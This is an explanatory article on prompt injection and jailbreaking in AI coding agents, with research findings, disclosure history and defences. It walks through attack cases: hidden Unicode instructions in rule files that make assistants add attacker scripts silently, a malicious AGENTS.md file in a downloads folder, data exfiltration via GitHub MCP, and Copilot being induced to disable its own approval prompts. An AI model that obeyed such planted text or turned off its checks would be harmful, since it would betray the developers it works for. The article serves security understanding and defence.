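# Prompt injection and jailbreaks in AI coding assistants and agent platforms

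## What coding agents are and how the two attacks differ

An AI coding assistant is a language model built into a code editor or a command line, where it reads, writes and runs code for a developer. Most current assistants work as agents, which means the model requests an action, receives the result and repeats this loop until the task is done. Agent platforms use the same loop for other kinds of work and connect the model to a user's email, documents and online accounts.

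Prompt injection and jailbreaking are two ways to make a coding agent do what it should not. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user or its operator (whoever set it up for a particular purpose) had written it. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained or configured it to refuse.

Both attacks are older than coding agents. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides coding tools into three generations: programs that completed lines of code (2020 to 2022), chat assistants that wrote code on request (2022 to 2024), and agents that open files, run commands and browse the web with little supervision (since 2024). A chat assistant's code could not harm a project until a developer copied it in, whereas an agent writes code into the project and runs it.

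### One bug fix, step by step

The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, assembles its input, carries out the actions it requests and enforces permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assembles this input. The harness puts several items before the developer's request: a list of the available tools, general instructions for the model, a description of the sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files and network connections a command can use), any standing instructions from the user, and a note of the current folder. Most of these items have a label, called a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give them. The roles, from highest to lowest, are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". These items and the request all go into the context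 window, the single sequence of text that the model receives.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example of a small repair. A developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file that handles logins. The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something, in this case run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of the login file and its test file, and the harness supplies both. The model next requests an edit to the login file and another test run, in which all three tests pass. Its last output reports the fix in a sentence and contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

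Bolin explains that after each tool call, the harness appends the call and its output to the earlier input and sends everything to the model again. Test results, file contents and web pages therefore join the same sequence as the developer's request. A single request can lead to hundreds of calls, and text that enters early is normally still there many calls later, although the harness replaces the conversation with a condensed version when the context window is nearly full.

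Suppose the developer had asked the agent to fix a bug that someone reported on the project's public page. The loop would then begin with a call that fetches the report, and a stranger's words would enter the context window the same way the test results did. The agent would be working as intended, since it would be of limited use for fixing bugs if it couldn't read bug reports.

### What the agent can reach

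Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists what the agent can access when a developer starts it in a project folder: the files there, files elsewhere with permission, the recent history of changes, notes saved from earlier sessions, and the terminal. The guide adds, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a typical developer's machine, the command line can often read credentials (the passwords, keys and access tokens for code repositories and cloud services) and can usually connect to the network. Claude Code also has built-in tools for searching the web and fetching pages. Developers can add more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data sources. Maloyan and Namiot list source code, credentials and keys first among the things attackers want from a coding agent.

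Permission settings limit this reach to a degree that depends on the product and the mode. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits a file or runs a shell command. In auto mode, which recent versions use from the start in interactive terminal sessions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the developer. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A developer can therefore widen the agent's reach considerably by connecting one more service, without changing the model.

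### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect. In direct injection, the attacker types hostile text into somebody else's application. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, describes a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer posts about remote work. Twitter users soon found that the bot would follow instructions they put in their posts, replying publicly under the startup's name.

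Indirect injection reaches the model through content it reads while working, such as a web page, a file or a bug report. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, which requires no access to the recruiter's system.

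In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The user might, for instance, describe a fictional setting in which those rules do not apply.

| Attack | Who supplies the hostile text | Whose interests it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Someone typing into another party's application | The operator of the application |
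| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider, through content the model reads | The user for whom the agent is working |
| Jailbreak | The user | The model's developer, and anyone the output later harms |

Indirect prompt injection is the main concern for coding agents, because the user owns the files and credentials at risk and has little reason to attack them.

The distinction between direct injection and jailbreaking is the hardest to maintain because the attacker types the prompt in both cases. Direct injection overrides the operator's instructions for one application, while jailbreaking gets past the refusals that the developer built into the model. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under Willison's definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack counts as prompt injection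 only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. Someone who persuades a bare chatbot to give forbidden advice has therefore jailbroken it without injecting anything. Even specialists have had trouble with the distinction. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes its writer's change of mind on the question, prompted by a public exchange that involved Willison and other researchers.

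Willison (2025) observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who equate prompt injection with jailbreaking often dismiss both, because they reason that a model that recites a dangerous recipe embarrasses only its vendor. But prompt injection of an agent with access to a company's code is a problem for that company.

### How the attacks came to light

In the first known report of prompt injection, the AI security company Preamble privately emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022 about a weakness it had found in GPT-3 when the model sorted text into categories. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within thirty minutes and that Preamble sent more examples the next day. The company published its account on 22 September.

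By then Riley Goodside had independently published the same weakness. In examples posted on Twitter on 11 September, Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to output something else, and GPT-3 obeyed it. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks and that the model must ignore them, but GPT-3 still obeyed the sentence. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with the original report to OpenAI and Goodside with the first public release.

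A day after Goodside's posts, Willison proposed the name now in use, "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers were already selling products that joined their own instructions and the customer's text into one string for GPT-3, so the behavior Goodside had posted about was a security flaw in those products.

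Preamble's private email began what security researchers call coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Many flaws reported this way receive a CVE number, an identifier in the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10.

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often prompt injection works in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, which distinguished two aims of an attack. Goal hijacking makes an application print a sentence of the attacker's choosing, and prompt leaking makes it reveal the operator's instructions. They tried simple handwritten attacks on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. Against text-davinci-002, the most capable GPT-3 version tested, hijacking succeeded in 58.6% of attempts and the best leaking attack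 in 23.6%. Hijacking succeeded less often against the four other versions, at rates between 13.8% and 30.5%. This may be because models that follow instructions better also follow planted ones better, but five versions of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule, and hijacking rates among the four weaker versions did not rise steadily with capability.

In all this work, researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Models had begun to fetch web pages and documents, so an attacker could plant instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve. The team showed this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page, invisible to the user, changed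 how the model behaved. The team also noted that an attacker could target code completion tools by planting text in code that a project imports from a public repository.

### Two cases that strain the distinction

Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which an attacker's website inserts instructions into whatever text a user copies from it. The user then pastes the text into a chat with the model, unaware that it contains instructions. This is better understood as an injection than as direct input, even though the instructions arrive in the user's own message, because the attacker is an outsider and the user is the victim. It also exposes a weakness in role labels, since the harness marks the pasted text as coming from the user, who sent it but did not write it.

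The distinction depends on what the user knows as well as who wrote the prompt. If the same user finds a stranger's jailbreak prompt on a forum and pastes it in to get a forbidden answer, that is a jailbreak, because the user has adopted the prompt's aim. Greshake and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, in which attackers persuade people to try a prompt in a language they cannot read. These users enter the prompt deliberately but do not know what it asks for, so they count as victims.

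The other difficult case is an injection that tells the model to do something it should refuse to do for anyone, such as write malware. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines jailbreaking by its effect on the model's safeguards. It does not require the attacker to be the user, and it includes jailbreaks meant to make a model invoke tools. By that definition, the attack is both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. It seems clearer to separate the attack into two steps. The outsider must first use prompt injection to make the model treat the planted text as an instruction, and then use jailbreak methods to keep the model from refusing it.

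Some early evidence suggests that the barriers are separate. When Perez and Ribeiro varied the sentence that their attack tried to make GPT-3 print, the attack succeeded 70.0% of the time with a harmless sentence, 58.6% with one expressing hatred of humans, and 49.3% with one calling for their deaths. The hostile content lowered the success rate but did not come close to stopping the attack. These were 2022 models printing sentences, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents. The separation still applies to agents, however, and it explains why training a model to refuse harmful requests is a poor defence against injection. Most of what an attacker wants from a coding agent looks harmless. A developer might also ask the agent to read a configuration file, run a script or post a comment, and such requests are harmful because of who is making them.

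### The four steps of an injection

Every injection against an agent goes through the same sequence.

1. **Text arrives.** An outsider puts text where the agent will read it. Greshake and colleagues separate passive delivery, in which the text waits on a page or in a repository, from active delivery, such as an email sent to the victim. The attacker needs no account on the victim's machine. The least capable attacker in the scheme of Maloyan and Namiot can do no more than post bug reports, code comments and web pages.
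2. **The model adopts it.** The model's next output follows the planted text, in place of the developer's request or alongside it. This can happen because nothing in the context window enforces a boundary between instructions and data. It does not happen every time: as Willison points out, models do not behave identically from one run to the next, so a text that fails once may succeed later.
3. **A tool acts.** The model produces a tool call and the harness carries it out with the developer's permissions. A permission rule or an attentive person can stop the call at this point. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the model then receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. A single denial therefore does not clear the planted text out of the context window.
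4. **Damage follows, or data leaves.** The agent deletes or alters something, or it sends private data to a place where the attacker can read it, which security researchers call exfiltration.

A published attack on the MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub follows this sequence in a setting similar to the bug fix above. In Willison's summary, the attacker files a report on a public project and the agent reads it. The agent then copies information from the developer's private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code), where the attacker can see it without having stolen a password or crashed any software.

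A person can also carry out the third step. A model with no tools can still give its user a false summary or a link to a malicious site, and Greshake and colleagues listed corrupted code suggestions among the possible results. A developer who accepts such a suggestion takes the action the harness would otherwise have taken.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: the agent can read private data, it takes in text that outsiders may have written, and it can send information out. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three can trick it into handing over private data. Even a tool that loads images from web addresses gives the agent enough external communication, because the request can carry stolen data. A link that the user clicks can do the same.

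An ordinary coding agent has this combination almost by default. It holds the project's source code and often the developer's credentials, it reads bug reports and web pages written by strangers, and it can use the network. Connecting tools from several suppliers, which MCP encourages, can complete the combination even when no single tool does, and then no single vendor can prevent it. Willison lists fourteen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of these cases promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. The models could still be injected afterwards, but attackers could no longer use the injection to steal data in the same way.

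The trifecta is attractive as a rule for users because they don't have to judge how easily a given model can be manipulated. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents data theft, whatever the model does with the planted text. But the rule covers only theft, and coding agents can do other kinds of harm. An agent that reads a hostile bug report could delete files or write a backdoor into the code it was supposed to repair, all without sending data to anyone. These attacks require only untrusted content and a tool that can change things, and a coding agent needs such a tool to fix the bug.

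## Why earlier software did not have this weakness

Confusion between instructions and data is much older than language models, but in most earlier software, programmers could restore the boundary between the two once they found where it had failed. SQL injection, after which Willison named prompt injection, is the clearest example.

### SQL injection and its fix

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, and its programmer builds each command by joining the visitor's input to some fixed text. When a visitor types "susan", the database receives this:

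`select * from users where username = 'susan'`

The quotation marks show where the name starts and ends. If the visitor's name is O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name after the O, and the database tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command and returns an error. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by typing a quotation mark followed by SQL, which can turn a request for one customer's record into a request for every customer's, or delete the whole table.

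A parameterised query removes the flaw. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder where the name should go, and the program passes the name along as a separate value:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The placeholder fixes the structure of the command in advance, so the database can only compare the name with its records, whatever characters the name contains. A search for O'Brien now finds the record. The database also treats the attacker's input as a customer name to search for, so nobody has to recognise it as an attack.

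The fix works only where programmers use it, and many still don't. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a *Secure by Design Alert* in March 2024, after attacks on a file transfer product affected thousands of organisations. Manufacturers were still shipping the flaw two decades after the fix became widely known, although any of them could have used it to remove the flaw completely.

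### The same program with a model

A program that sorts bug reports might join an instruction, "label this issue", to the text a stranger submitted and send both to a model. This program has the same design as the careless database query. If the report contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it.

In September 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query that would let a programmer send GPT-3 the instruction and the data as separate parameters. A reader replied that one version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately, and that injections in the data still worked. By April 2023 Willison thought the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture of language models at the time. The two parameters stay separate only until they reach the model. A database keeps the name out of the command throughout, whereas a model has to process the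 instruction and the bug report together to label anything.

Escaping, an older and weaker remedy for SQL injection, doesn't work against prompt injection either. A program that escapes its input puts a marker in front of each character that has a special meaning in SQL, so that the database reads the character literally. This is possible because SQL has a formal grammar and a short list of such characters, whereas an instruction in English doesn't have to contain any particular word or symbol. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a programmer known as glyph, who objected that such fixes correct syntax errors and that a prompt has no formal syntax.

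The program also could not delete everything that sounds like an order, because a good bug report gives the steps that reproduce the fault, such as "open this page" or "run that command." The model needs to read those steps to label the report correctly, and a coding agent may need to carry them out.

### Why models adopt stray instructions

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The word "delete" becomes the same vector whether it appears in a developer's request or a stranger's bug report. In later layers, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw information from earlier text, whatever its source. The model has to infer from context whether a sentence is an instruction or just material to read.

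Role labels such as "system" and "user" supply some of that context, but the markers that carry these labels are tokens too, and text in a tool's output can imitate them. Software on the server, which the attacker does not control, determines whether the model receives an imitation as one reserved token, identical to the genuine marker, or as a series of ordinary word pieces. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) encoded the imitations as ordinary word pieces, and the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal) fell by 39 to 66 percentage points in three of four families of open models.

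This encoding is language models' closest equivalent to escaping in SQL, and it is worth doing, but it is much weaker. In Qwen3-8B, a model from the fourth family, the rate fell by only 8 points because the model recognised the imitation from its wording. The standard setting that performs the encoding also does not encode some of the markers around tool output. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of the 67 distinct configurations they examined.

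Even a marker that nobody could forge would help only as far as models rely on markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal state which role it had assigned to a piece of text. When they labelled user-style text as tool output, the classifiers for three of the models still gave a 79% to 88% probability that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Researchers can run this test only on models whose internals they can inspect, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models.

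A model therefore learns from examples which source to obey, and it sometimes obeys the wrong one. Developers can make these failures rarer through training. But as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, when the separation is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an optimiser to search for cases where it fails. Even a 99% success rate is not reassuring, because attackers look for the remaining failures rather than encountering them by chance.

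Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put the problem in mathematical form. Suppose a detector must decide whether an internal representation came from trusted or untrusted text, and that each is equally likely. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two kinds of representation differ, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If TV were 0.9, the best possible detector would still be wrong one time in twenty. Pant and colleagues combine this result with two others: untrusted text enters the calculations that decide what the model does, and finite training cannot cover every way of encoding the same content. They conclude that a model of this type cannot guarantee perfect protection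 from within.

The proof depends on the two kinds of representation overlapping. Representations of single tokens do overlap, since instructions and bug reports share a vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that representations deeper in the network, which also reflect context, overlap too. The theorem also concerns only guarantees, so a model could still resist nearly every attack in practice.

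### The NCSC argument and the confused deputy

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. David C first notes that in SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, the attacker supplies data and the system executes it as an instruction. In cross-site scripting, a browser runs code that an attacker has planted in a web page. In a buffer overflow, an attacker's input exceeds the memory set aside for it, and the processor may run it as code.

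According to David C, engineers can fix flaws such as SQL injection because the system already handles instructions and data differently. A database engine carries out instructions, but it stores data or uses it in a query, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model uses all its input in the same way, to predict the next token, so a fix has no existing difference to enforce. Developers can scan for injections, train models to prioritise instructions, or mark which text is data, but David C sees all these measures as attempts to add a distinction that the technology inherently lacks. David C therefore concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

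David C then proposes a different comparison, calling the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the file and destroyed the billing information.

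Nobody had broken into anything, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmer wrote it. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. It should have used the company's permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the debugging output. He proposed using capabilities, which are like keys that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a key to the output file, and a user without a key to the billing file could not make the compiler overwrite it.

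A coding agent that reads a bug report is in a similar position, because it has the developer's permissions while it processes a stranger's text. But Hardy's remedy works only if the deputy can identify whom it is acting for at each moment. The compiler could do this because different parts of its code produced the statistics and the debugging output. When a model requests a command, all the text in its context window may have contributed to the request, and nothing in the output reliably shows whose instructions led to it. This seems to be the best reason for David C's word "inherently".

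Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than wait for a complete fix. David C suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. The article also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected.

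One step in the argument is a little too strong. A trained model does represent roles to some extent, or Ye and colleagues could not have trained classifiers to read them. But the model lacks a mechanism that forces its behaviour to follow the correct role. A different design could add one, and David C's "may never" allows for that.

### Older attacks that look similar

Several earlier attacks resemble prompt injection closely enough to cast doubt on its novelty. Macro viruses spread widely in the 1990s inside word-processor documents, which could carry small programs called macros. People who opened what they took for a letter unknowingly ran a program. A malicious software project works similarly, since building it, or sometimes just opening it in an editor, can run scripts that its author put there. Coding agents have made some of these old editor features more dangerous.

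Cross-site scripting is an even closer match to indirect injection. An attacker posts a comment that contains code, a website copies the comment into its page without filtering it, and the browsers of later visitors run the code with access to those visitors' accounts. As with a hostile bug report, an outsider plants text and the victim's software acts on it with the victim's authority.

In each of these cases, however, the hostile instructions are in a formal language, and the software that runs them follows exact rules that the vendor can change. A word processor can block macros in files from the internet, an editor can require the user's approval before running a project's scripts, and a website can encode comments so that browsers display them as plain text.

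The repairs were not always quick or complete. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, which researchers had described by 1972 but which took roughly three decades of layered defences to contain. Processors gained the ability to mark memory as data and block its execution, operating systems began to randomise memory addresses, and programmers moved to languages that prevent the error. No single measure was enough. Earlier software also confused data with instructions, sometimes for decades, but engineers could eventually enforce a boundary between them.

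Phishing is a closer precedent. A phishing email persuades an employee to use legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. It is written in ordinary language and works on only some people, and a new wording may succeed after a filter blocks the old one. Organisations have never eliminated phishing. They train their staff, limit what each account can do and watch for damage, which is close to what David C recommends for language models.

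Prompt injection is new because it targets software in which ordinary language acts as the program and the interpreter is probabilistic. Programmers could test a fix to earlier software and rely on it, but a fix for one wording of a prompt injection leaves others that still work. Willison wrote in 2022 that no number of automated tests could rule out an unforeseen phrasing, and that the defences have to be checked again from the start with each new version of a model. Attackers also no longer need to know how to program.

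A model is also an easier target than an employee in one respect, because an attacker who knows which model an agent uses can often get access to the same model and test attacks on it privately. Someone phishing a company usually gets only a few attempts before somebody raises the alarm. However, vendors can retrain a model for all its users at once, which no company can do with its staff.

### What jailbreaks presuppose

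Jailbreaks depend on a program deciding whether to comply based on what the user wants it to do, which earlier software rarely did. A compiler translates a virus the same way it translates a payroll program. A file system checks whether an account has permission to open a file, and the user can't change the result with a persuasive explanation of why they need it. People who "jailbroke" their phones removed the manufacturer's restrictions by exploiting programming errors, which the manufacturer could then correct.

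A model's refusal comes from the same calculation as the rest of its output, and the user supplies much of the input. Pant and colleagues therefore count refusal among the decisions that text can improperly influence, alongside permission to use a tool. They hold that such decisions may depend on what a request means but not on how it is encoded. Zou and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that models do not meet this standard. Adding a string of characters with no relevant meaning to a harmful request could turn a refusal into compliance, and the same strings worked on several models.

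Some earlier software could also be fooled by the content it judged. Spammers have always reworded their messages to get past spam filters. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several US universities and other organisations, notes that attackers repeatedly evaded the defences built into image-recognition models before language models became common. But a spam filter that is fooled only lets a message through, whereas a language model carries out the attacker's request, and a coding agent can then run the code it has written.

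A boundary between instructions and data would do little to stop jailbreaks, because they come from the user, who is entitled to give the coding agent instructions.

### Could a different architecture restore the boundary?

The most direct reply to David C on prompt injection is that engineers could build the missing distinction into the model. Pant and colleagues exempt such designs from their theorem if the separation is strict. A model could process trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a narrow connection between them, or its attention mechanism could block untrusted text from reaching the calculations that control its actions. Software outside the model could also make the decisions about tools instead, which is a system-design defence.

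The designs that researchers have tested so far are less strict. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a token its usual vector when it appears in an instruction and a version rotated by 90 degrees when it appears in data. The surrounding software decides which text is data, so an attacker cannot change a token's status by changing the wording. The team trained six models of up to 13 billion parameters with this method, without showing them any attacks. On average, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a set of text tasks and from 15.3% to 8.8% on code tasks. On another benchmark, the drop was proportionally smaller, from 45% to 36%.

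To check that the rotation was responsible, the team gave injected text the unrotated vectors that normally belong to instructions, and the model followed the injections almost twice as often. However, a model can evidently represent the difference between instructions and data and still follow injected instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier could distinguish the two perfectly from the first layer onwards, yet on one benchmark 41.3% of attacks still succeeded, against 43.3% without ASIDE.

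*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) modifies the model's attention mechanism, which runs in many parallel units called heads. The method gives each head a set of learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and the markers between them. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the developer's request and a web page. If its gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the request then gets about 91% of the attention and the page about 9%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the page. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 numbers.

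The team tested this with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. In one test, a separate model learned by trial and error to rewrite injections until they worked. The table gives the highest success rate any of these trained attackers reached. The comparison is SecAlign, a leading method that trains a model to ignore injected instructions without changing its architecture.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
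|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

These large improvements suggest that David C may prove too pessimistic about separation inside the model, but the gates still give weaker protection than a parameterised query. Attackers with full access to the model's internals reached a 50% success rate against the gates too, although they needed roughly three times as much computation. The gates also don't provide the strict separation that Pant and colleagues have in mind, because they reduce attention to untrusted text without cutting it off.

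Separation can also make a model less useful. With the gates, the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed when not under attack fell from 33.7% to 18.3% on one of four agent benchmarks, though it stayed close to the original or improved on the other three. ASIDE did much worse in the same study because models that used it mostly lost the ability to produce working tool calls. Three of the study's researchers had also worked on ASIDE, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it, but ASIDE's designers had tested it only on single exchanges, not on agents.

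Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, raise the more basic objection that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would be the wrong boundary. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. The approval is a statement of fact, and if it is true, the agent should act on it. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse genuine requests, while one that believes them will act on forged ones. They argue informally that no fixed rule avoids both errors when the agent cannot check the claim. In one of their tests, an automated attacker that kept adjusting the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

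They also tested SecAlign on a Llama model whose user had asked only for a summary of some emails, so it should not have replied to any. Without SecAlign, the model replied to 49.8% of emails that merely invited an automatic answer and to 54.0% of those that falsely claimed prior authorisation. With SecAlign, the figures rose to 85.1% and 88.2%. The false claim made little difference in either case. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that false claims of authority sway models, but it shows that training against injections can make a model worse at keeping to what its user asked for.

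Shilov and colleagues concede much of this. Their gates enforce a boundary that someone else has to define, and they note that some tasks, such as installing a software package, legitimately require an agent to follow outside instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with the way browsers load code while a page is open. A browser fetches each script from a stated address and can run it in a sandbox with few permissions. A coding agent that follows a stranger's installation guide usually has no reliable record of who wrote it, and it runs the steps with whatever permissions it already has.

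## Attacks on assistants inside the code editor

A developer who downloads a stranger's project usually wants to look at the code before running it. A coding assistant weakens that precaution because it reads the project's files as soon as the developer gives it a task, and it can act on what they contain. The harm planted text can do depends on how the assistant loads it and which actions the assistant can take without asking.

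### Where the text sits and how the assistant loads it

Attackers can plant text most directly in a rule file, a project file that an assistant loads as standing instructions. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that OpenAI's Codex, the AI code editor Cursor and other tools share a rule file format called AGENTS.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in projects that don't have its own file, CLAUDE.md. A single planted file can therefore reach users of several assistants.

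Rule files enter the context window early and stay there. The security engineer Marc David notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) that Codex reads rule files before it does any work. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026), their contents also remain in the context window when the harness condenses a long conversation. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) adds AGENTS.md to every Copilot Chat request.

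Text elsewhere in a project reaches the model only if the agent encounters it during a task. An agent setting up a project will open the README, which introduces the project to newcomers. When the agent reads code, it also reads the comments. File names enter the context window when the agent lists a folder, even if it never opens the files. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* includes file names among the places where attackers can hide instructions.

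Coding assistants seldom need permission to read files. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a 2025 post on a security research blog, reports that Claude Code never asked before reading a file in the project. Asking would be tedious, since developers mostly want the tool to read the project. The first permission request that can stop an attack therefore usually comes when the assistant tries to save a file, run a command or fetch a web page.

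### Hidden text in rule files

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, March 2025) describes an attack that the security company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. Developers often copy rule files from public collections, and few check them as they would check code.

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes some characters with no visible shape, such as those that control the direction of text. Karliner used these to hide instructions in a rule file about good practice for web pages. A person who opened the file saw only the ordinary rules, but the model also received the hidden characters and could interpret them.

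Karliner then asked Cursor for a simple web page. The page it produced loaded a script from a site under the attacker's control, and Cursor's reply did not mention the script because the hidden text in Karliner's file contained an instruction not to. The injection also used a jailbreak technique, presenting the script as a security requirement so that the model would not refuse to add it. A second demonstration showed the same attack in Copilot.

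The attack requires no unusual permission, since the developer asked for a web page and expected the assistant to save one. The harm occurs when people visit the page. The rule file affects every session of everyone on the team until someone removes it, and it often remains in the project when other developers copy it. GitHub's page for reviewing proposed changes did not display the hidden characters either, so a maintainer could accept a poisoned rule file without seeing anything wrong.

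Karliner reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor answered on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it kept that position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, however, GitHub (2025) announced that its website would show a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who review a file on the website, but it does not change what an assistant receives.

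Karliner's demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often it does. Embrace The Red later tried invisible instructions on Copilot and found them much less reliable than visible ones, partly because models often refused to follow them.

Attackers may not need invisible text if nobody reads the rule file. In October 2026 Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file planted in the browser's downloads folder on a customer's machine. Marc David describes the file as a long document that looked like ordinary engineering notes, with an instruction near the end to install a known malicious package. Forever Security, which sells monitoring for AI agents, blocked the installation before any code ran. It could not determine how the file had arrived, but it showed that a web page can save such a file without the user clicking anything. If a developer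 then starts an agent in the downloads folder, the agent treats the file as the project's rules.

When the company ran the file in an isolated machine, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code was less susceptible, leaking a login token in about half of the tests, which used a different file that the company had written. David could not check the company's figures on how many people run agents in that folder. Forever Security argues that no patch can simply remove the problem, because the assistants are built to load rule files. This seems slightly overstated, since a vendor could make its agent ignore rule files in the downloads folder.

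### Assistants that change their own settings

Karliner's attack altered the code an assistant wrote. Other attacks in 2025 achieved remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. In both Copilot and Cursor, these attacks worked through a configuration file that the assistant could edit.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains the Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and its changes took effect immediately. One of those files could hold a setting that turned off every approval prompt. Text planted in a code comment or a bug report could therefore make Copilot change that setting and then run any command. Assistants need to write files, and some developers want to work without prompts, but it was a mistake to keep the permission settings in a file that the assistant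 could change.

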